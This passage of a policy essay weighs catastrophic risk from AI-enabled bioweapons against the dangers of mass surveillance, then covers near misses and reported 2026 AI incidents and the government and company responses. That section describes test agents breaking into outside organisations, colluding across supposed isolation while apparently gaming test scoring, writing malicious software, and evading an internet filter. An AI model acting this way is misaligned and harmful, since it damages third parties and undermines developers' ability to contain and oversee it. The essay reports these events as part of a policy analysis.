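The experts judged protective measures in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, their median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent with two sets of measures. First, AI companies would have to keep the parameters of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass their safeguards. Second, major economies would have to make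 DNA companies screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

No government has adopted this whole package, so the 0.4 per cent figure shows what stricter rules might achieve and isn't a forecast under current policies.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers then imply a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3. But an expert who had thought the test very hard might reasonably decide, once a model passed it, that passing was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

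Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 trial in which novices attempted tasks related to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest at 16 per cent. After learning the result, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

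Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5 per cent without it. This fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

The estimates behind the medians varied widely. In the first round of that survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent a year, a 200-fold difference. Over ten years, those rates amount to risks of 0.05 per cent and almost 10 per cent, and people at the two ends could sensibly favor opposite policies.

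The forecasts also concern much smaller disasters than the one in Bostrom's hypothesis. His threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths is 12,000 times the 100,000 used in the forecasts, so the chance of devastation must be lower than these figures, though the surveys don't show by how much. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and checks designed to catch attackers may do little to prevent accidents.

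A second estimate gives similar numbers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist at 0.1 per cent. The chance rises to 0.6 per cent in a scenario where AI enables a further 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The increase amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. The agreement with the institute's survey is only modest support, because the institute also helped run a forecasting survey for this study.

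Superforecasters and specialists also disagree about longer periods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest subject experts, made forecasts, discussed them in groups and revised them. The paper treats the results as probably the best estimates available, but warns that they may be wrong. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster put the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1 per cent, and the median biorisk expert put it at 0.85 per cent. They differed more on the biological risks that people create, for which past epidemics offer the least guidance, and the superforecasters generally gave lower figures.

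### What a yearly risk adds up to

People who accept a residual risk accept it again every year. The table shows how three yearly risks accumulate if they stay constant, and the total risk over all future time if they instead fall by a tenth each year.

| Risk in the first year | Over 10 years, if constant | Over 50 years, if constant | Over all time, if it falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
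| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 40% |

The last column nearly matches the ten-year column because the falling risks add up to ten times the first year's risk (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on equals 10). So if defenses cut the risk by a tenth each year, a danger that never quite disappears carries about the same total risk as a constant one that ends after a decade.

For a catastrophe that just meets Bostrom's threshold, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths annually, close to the number who die in road accidents. A 1 per cent risk amounts to 12 million, and a 5 per cent risk to 60 million, about as many as now die each year from all causes. These figures leave out the suffering of survivors and the loss of future generations if civilization never recovers.

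How long the danger lasts also affects what a temporary sacrifice can achieve. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, civilization can expect to last about 100 years, and removing all risk for ten years would add ten years to that. But if the danger would have ended after those ten years anyway, the same measure would remove about a 10 per cent chance of losing everything that came afterwards. Drastic measures are therefore easiest to justify when the danger is severe and brief.

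One of Tabarrok's readers suggested using unusually strong surveillance and enforcement only until such a period had passed. Tabarrok answered that this would work only if people had a reliable way to take the powers back. A government that was supposed to give up its powers when the danger ended would have a motive to keep finding danger.

### Weighing catastrophe against lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability, which he calls guesswork, that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The figure comes from his chapter on totalitarianism in a book about global catastrophic risks, and he quotes it in a 2008 post on Econlib.

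Spread evenly, 5 per cent over a thousand years is about 0.5 per cent a century, or 0.005 per cent a year. Comparing that with a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe understates the danger of world government, because Caplan's 5 per cent includes all the futures in which no world government forms. His chapter puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. The 25 per cent figure is the relevant one for anybody proposing a world government, and Caplan warns that uniting against threats to humanity may prove more dangerous than the threats.

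Past totalitarian states caused more than 100 million deaths in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, but they didn't last. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or were so by accident.

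A world regime would probably last longer than past totalitarian states, which have usually fallen to war, resistance or failed successions. It would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and Bostrom's freedom tags would make resistance much harder to organise. It would still have to replace its leaders when they died.

Whether such a system is worth having depends on how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with catastrophe. As a rough calculation, suppose a world authority cut the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 0.1 per cent a year, or from 39 to 5 per cent over 50 years, but raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 1 to 15 per cent. Catastrophe would become about 35 percentage points less likely and tyranny 14 points more likely, so the authority would be worth having only if tyranny were less than about two and a half times as bad as catastrophe. If the authority instead cut the annual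 risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, for the same rise in the chance of tyranny, tyranny would have to be less than a third as bad.

How the harms compare depends on which catastrophe people have in mind. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. A thousand years of totalitarian rule would probably be worse than a disaster that barely met Bostrom's threshold. Extinction would be worse than either, because even a very durable tyranny might end.

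Caplan's probabilities deserve little trust, because nobody has ever observed a world government or will live to check a thousand-year forecast. He also made the estimates before modern AI, which makes mass surveillance cheaper. Research on the subject is immature. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, says in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that it is unsure what some of the useful work would look like. Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that favor more governance against equally extreme ones that favor less. He also worries that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

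These doubts apply equally to the estimates of catastrophe. The 1 per cent yearly risk of devastation is a guess, so a reader who dismisses Caplan's 25 per cent as a guess has the same reason to doubt the 1 per cent.

### Whether to accept the risk

Caplan thinks that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He writes that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while many that waged "total war" on it suffered stagnation and famine. By the same reasoning, a government that builds a panopticon might impose a guaranteed harm to prevent a catastrophe that would never have happened.

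Accepting the risk also keeps options open, because a society can still adopt stricter controls when it has better evidence but may be unable to abolish a powerful authority once it has created one. People have lived with the danger of nuclear war for about 80 years without agreeing to a world government, and most would probably make the same choice again.

The case against Caplan's view begins with his own figure. He writes that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. But if there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of humanity, each person's risk of dying in one is 1,500 in a million every year. To stay calm for the reason he gives, Caplan has to believe that the danger is thousands of times smaller than that.

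His method of valuing risk supports the same conclusion. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people is worth $70 billion. By the same method, a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of devastation costs about $12 trillion a year. Even at $1 million per life, the cost would be almost 50 times the price of respirators for a tenth of the world's population. Someone who accepts the remaining risk therefore still has good reason to pay for the cheap measures first.

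The analogy with poverty is also weak. A country can reverse a bad economic policy, and other countries can learn from the mistake, but a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. Countries that accept the risk also impose it on others. A government that leaves private DNA orders unscreened exposes people abroad who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the freedom it protects.

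An accepted risk may grow over time. If it doubled every year, a risk of 0.1 per cent would become 1 per cent in a little over three years. Accepting it is safe only if somebody keeps measuring it and governments agree beforehand on the level at which they would stop accepting it.

With that condition, accepting a residual risk of about 0.1 per cent a year is easier to defend than having a world authority monitor everyone, because such a system could gain little and go badly wrong. A risk of 1 per cent a year might be tolerable for a decade if there were specific reasons to expect it to fall, such as factories already producing enough respirators and air filters. If the risk stays at 5 per cent a year, catastrophe within a few decades is more likely than not, and even a serious chance of tyranny could be the smaller danger.

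## Using near misses to get prevention in place in time

Hardly any government has bought respirators for all its essential workers, although respirators cost very little compared with the harm they could prevent. People seldom spend money or give up power because of arguments about disasters that have never happened. The hope is that a near miss would frighten governments into acting while leaving nearly everyone alive.

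Bostrom has two doubts about waiting for a near miss. First, some dangers may give no clear warning, and without one, he writes, the will to act "may never materialize". Second, institutions may take longer to build than the warning allows. A clear warning could even come after the deadline for prevention if some people kept denying the danger until it was too late.

A simple model combines the two doubts. Suppose limited incidents and catastrophes both happen at random, with nine limited incidents for every catastrophe. The chance that a limited incident comes first is then 90 per cent. If governments start building protection after that incident and need *B* years, the chance that they finish before a catastrophe is 0.9 × exp(−*rB*), where *r* is the expected number of catastrophes a year.

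| Expected catastrophes per year | Protection takes four years | Protection takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 74% |

Preparation before the warning therefore matters most when the danger is greatest. The model also assumes that people act on the first warning. If they act on only one warning in three, the chance that a useful warning comes before the first catastrophe falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

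The ratio of nine to one is invented, and it may be much lower for engineered diseases. If a pathogen spreads well enough to be noticed, it may already be the catastrophe. Failed attacks give a warning only if somebody recognises them, and the officials who investigated Aum Shinrikyo's biological release in 1993 did not recognise it as an attack.

### How people read a lucky escape

Even an obvious near miss can make people feel safer. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes experiments in which students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. They rated the manager who had avoided failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and only failure significantly changed the ratings.

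In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They seem to have felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking officials to estimate that probability may therefore not reveal that a near miss has made them complacent.

Foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

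A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves.

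A near miss can justify lowering the estimated chance that an incident ends in disaster, but it is a mistake to ignore what it shows about how often incidents happen. Suppose people think that either 10 or 50 per cent of a certain kind of incident ends in disaster, and consider the two equally likely, so their average estimate is 30 per cent. After one harmless incident, that estimate should fall to about 24 per cent. But if the incident also leads them to expect one every five years instead of every twenty, their estimate of the yearly risk of disaster should rise from 1.5 to about 4.9 per cent.

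### When a shock changes policy

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as focusing events in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. Most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the debate.

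Attention doesn't guarantee a new policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster* that school shootings in the United States get enormous coverage but seldom change the law, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Governments also often respond to a disaster by giving existing programs more money without asking whether they work. According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, opportunities for change seldom follow a single event. They tend to come after repeated experience of a problem, and close when the public and the media lose interest.

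The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

COVID-19 fits the pattern badly. DeLeo and colleagues compared case numbers for several diseases with how often those diseases were mentioned in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, but by early 2021 it had not produced robust lessons for future outbreaks. A typical focusing event is sudden and concentrated on one place or group, whereas the pandemic developed over months, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. Biology may therefore be a field where even a major warning is hard to turn into prevention.

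### Cuba, Chernobyl and Tokyo

Three frightening events of the twentieth century led to quick and lasting measures, but none removed the underlying danger.

| Event | Early measures | Time taken | What lasted | What stayed dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A US–Soviet hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests | 8 and 9 months | Both | The two arsenals more than doubled by 1986 |
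| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping other countries | 5 months | Both | Modified reactors of the same type still run in Russia |
| Tokyo subway attack, March 1995 | A Japanese law against sarin, and Japan's ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 1 and 6 months | Both | The treaty on biological weapons still has no routine inspections |

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took about half a day to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline addressed this delay without requiring either side to give up any weapons. The test ban ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries continued testing underground.

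Chernobyl killed people and contaminated a large area, so it was a disaster rather than a lucky escape, though a very limited one by Bostrom's standard. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The new treaty required governments to report any accident that might spread radiation across a border. A wider treaty on nuclear plant safety took until 1994 to negotiate and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

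Soviet engineers also had warnings before Chernobyl. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad partially melted down in 1975, and tests at another plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. Neither warning led to an adequate repair before the same flaw contributed to the explosion.

Japan's police had a warning too. After Aum's nerve gas attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, they focused on an innocent resident whose wife had been severely injured by the gas. Aum carried out a larger attack in Tokyo nine months later.

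Most of the quick measures were already under way when a shock gave governments a reason to finish them. Negotiators had discussed a test ban since 1958. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on accident reports and emergency assistance shortly before Chernobyl, and diplomats then turned them into treaties. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but hadn't ratified it before the Tokyo attack. By contrast, Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups, came nine years after that attack and followed a different scandal.

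### Restraint without an accident

Scientists sometimes hold back from dangerous research without needing a near miss. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial cell built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

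In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a long technical report. Some of them had worked towards creating these bacteria. They recommended that nobody try to make them, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

The mirror bacteria case is a counterexample to the idea that only a scare brings restraint. But the sacrifice was small, since nobody was selling mirror bacteria, few laboratories could work towards them, and many harmless uses of mirror-image molecules could continue. Frontier AI companies would have to give up products that bring in billions of dollars. The warning is also only a recommendation, and it hasn't been tested because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet.

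### The AI incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

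On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

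Hundreds of agents attacked a real company together, and the victim noticed the attack before the developer knew who was responsible. The harm was limited partly because of what the agents happened to be looking for, which nobody had chosen as a safety measure. A reassuring account would emphasise that the companies contained the agents and that nobody is known to have died, treating these events as what Tinsley and colleagues call disasters that did not happen.

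These incidents are still weak evidence about some parts of the dilemma. They show that AI agents can start attacks nobody requested, but they don't show that a terrorist could get useful help from a protected model or that anyone could make a pathogen. Responses to them may therefore improve control over AI agents but do much less against biological threats, where defenses look weakest.

### What the companies and governments did

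The companies responded first. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI found that an agent in training had got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause of training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network, so the pause on testing evidently ended or had exceptions.

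On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can keep that promise without its rivals' cooperation, but if it slows down alone, it may lose its lead. Anthropic later decided to delay its next model, but that decision didn't bind its rivals.

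The White House accord followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Donald Trump called it morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The administration also issued an executive order that day, but such orders direct federal agencies and can't by themselves create general duties for private companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

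The accord acquired deadlines on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the main ones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls.
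- By the same date, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls should stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which happened in July. They should also cover biological safety, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), and the companies plan to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But none of these milestones requires a company to stop training after a serious incident or lets the government penalize a company that misses a date.

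### The American and Chinese channel

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical commitments from the two sides, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

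The July attack shows why such a channel could help. In November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered the other's sensitive infrastructure. A hotline would need rules for such a case, and the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the two governments still had to define an incident and decide who would be at each end of the line.

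They had not visibly done so by the next summit on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious incidents, though it was still unclear what this would cover or how it would work. Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in foreign data centers. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

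US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He wanted governments to work out, before that happened, how such mistakes could start or escalate a war.

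| Response | Can anyone enforce it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Only OpenAI | A newer model exists, and AISI has tested it |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | No | Two companies have promised embedded evaluators; there is no binding industry-wide limit |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | The first deadlines are weeks away |
| US–China incident channel | Neither side can compel the other | Its rules remain unclear |
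| Human control of military AI | No | There is no published text |

The laws that do bind some developers, such as the incident reporting requirements in California and the European Union, were passed before the July attack.

Five months is too soon to call the response a failure, since the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a hotline. The broadest promises also came after several disclosures, so the succession of incidents may matter more than the first one, as research on focusing events would predict. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused those promises, because Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet.

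### What to prepare before the next one

Governments can write the rules for an incident channel while relations are calm. A short draft could define a reportable incident, name an office in each country that answers at any hour, and set a deadline for the first message. It could also specify what each side may keep secret, since neither will reveal how its best cyberweapons work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a broad arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An incident channel requires much less trust than such a treaty. At home, the Senate bill on DNA screening is already drafted, and Congress could pass it after a biological near miss.

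Companies could also agree in advance on what triggers a pause. For example, if an AI agent broke into an outside system without permission, the company might stop training that model until an independent evaluator approved resuming. This would make it harder for executives to decide after each near miss that the incident wasn't serious enough to justify a pause.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* recommends building the government's ability to regulate before anyone knows which rules it will need. The government would protect employees who warn officials about dangers, let agencies update legal definitions quickly, share information with allied governments, and require companies to report information about their most capable models. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems plausible for required reporting but less so for compulsory testing,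 which they also consider.

Aviation shows why reports have to reach competitors. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and their plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the United States opened a confidential reporting system. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs it, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

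A similar system for AI would have to encourage reporting by protecting people from punishment, without letting companies escape the consequences of recklessness by filing a report. Reports could go first to an independent body that removes trade secrets and warns other developers. Anthropic's July disclosure covered incidents from as early as April, so other companies learned of some of them about three months after they happened.

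Counting near misses would also help people estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. If there were 20 serious incidents in a year and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 18 per cent. Investigators would still have to estimate the 1 per cent, but they could base it on how far each incident got and what stopped it. A rise in reports might only mean that companies had begun looking harder, so the count alone could be misleading.

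### When fear produces the wrong law

A shock helps any proposal that is ready, including a bad one. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and some of its provisions resembled powers that officials had already sought. One section let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The NSA later used that section, with a secret court's approval, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

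An expiry date didn't prevent this. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. Most people learned about the bulk collection only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The following year, a federal privacy board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the program in 2015. Emergency powers therefore need public reports as well as an expiry date, because legislators can't judge whether to renew a power without knowing how officials have used it.

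Japan's treatment of Aum after the subway attack was more restrained. In 1997, an official commission refused to dissolve the group under an old law against subversion. A narrower law passed in 1999 allowed the authorities to inspect the premises of groups that had committed mass murder and require reports about their members and property. Each surveillance order lasts up to three years, and the authorities must justify each new one. They have renewed the orders against Aum's successors ever since, so the time limit has not ended the surveillance, but the law still targets particular groups rather than the whole population.

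Japan could limit surveillance in this way because investigators had identified the attackers. After an anonymous release of a pathogen, officials wouldn't know whom to watch, and the pressure to watch everyone would be much greater. If plans to distribute respirators, clean the air in crowded buildings and screen every DNA order were already written and paid for, a government under pressure to act within days would have other ways to respond and less reason to turn to mass surveillance.
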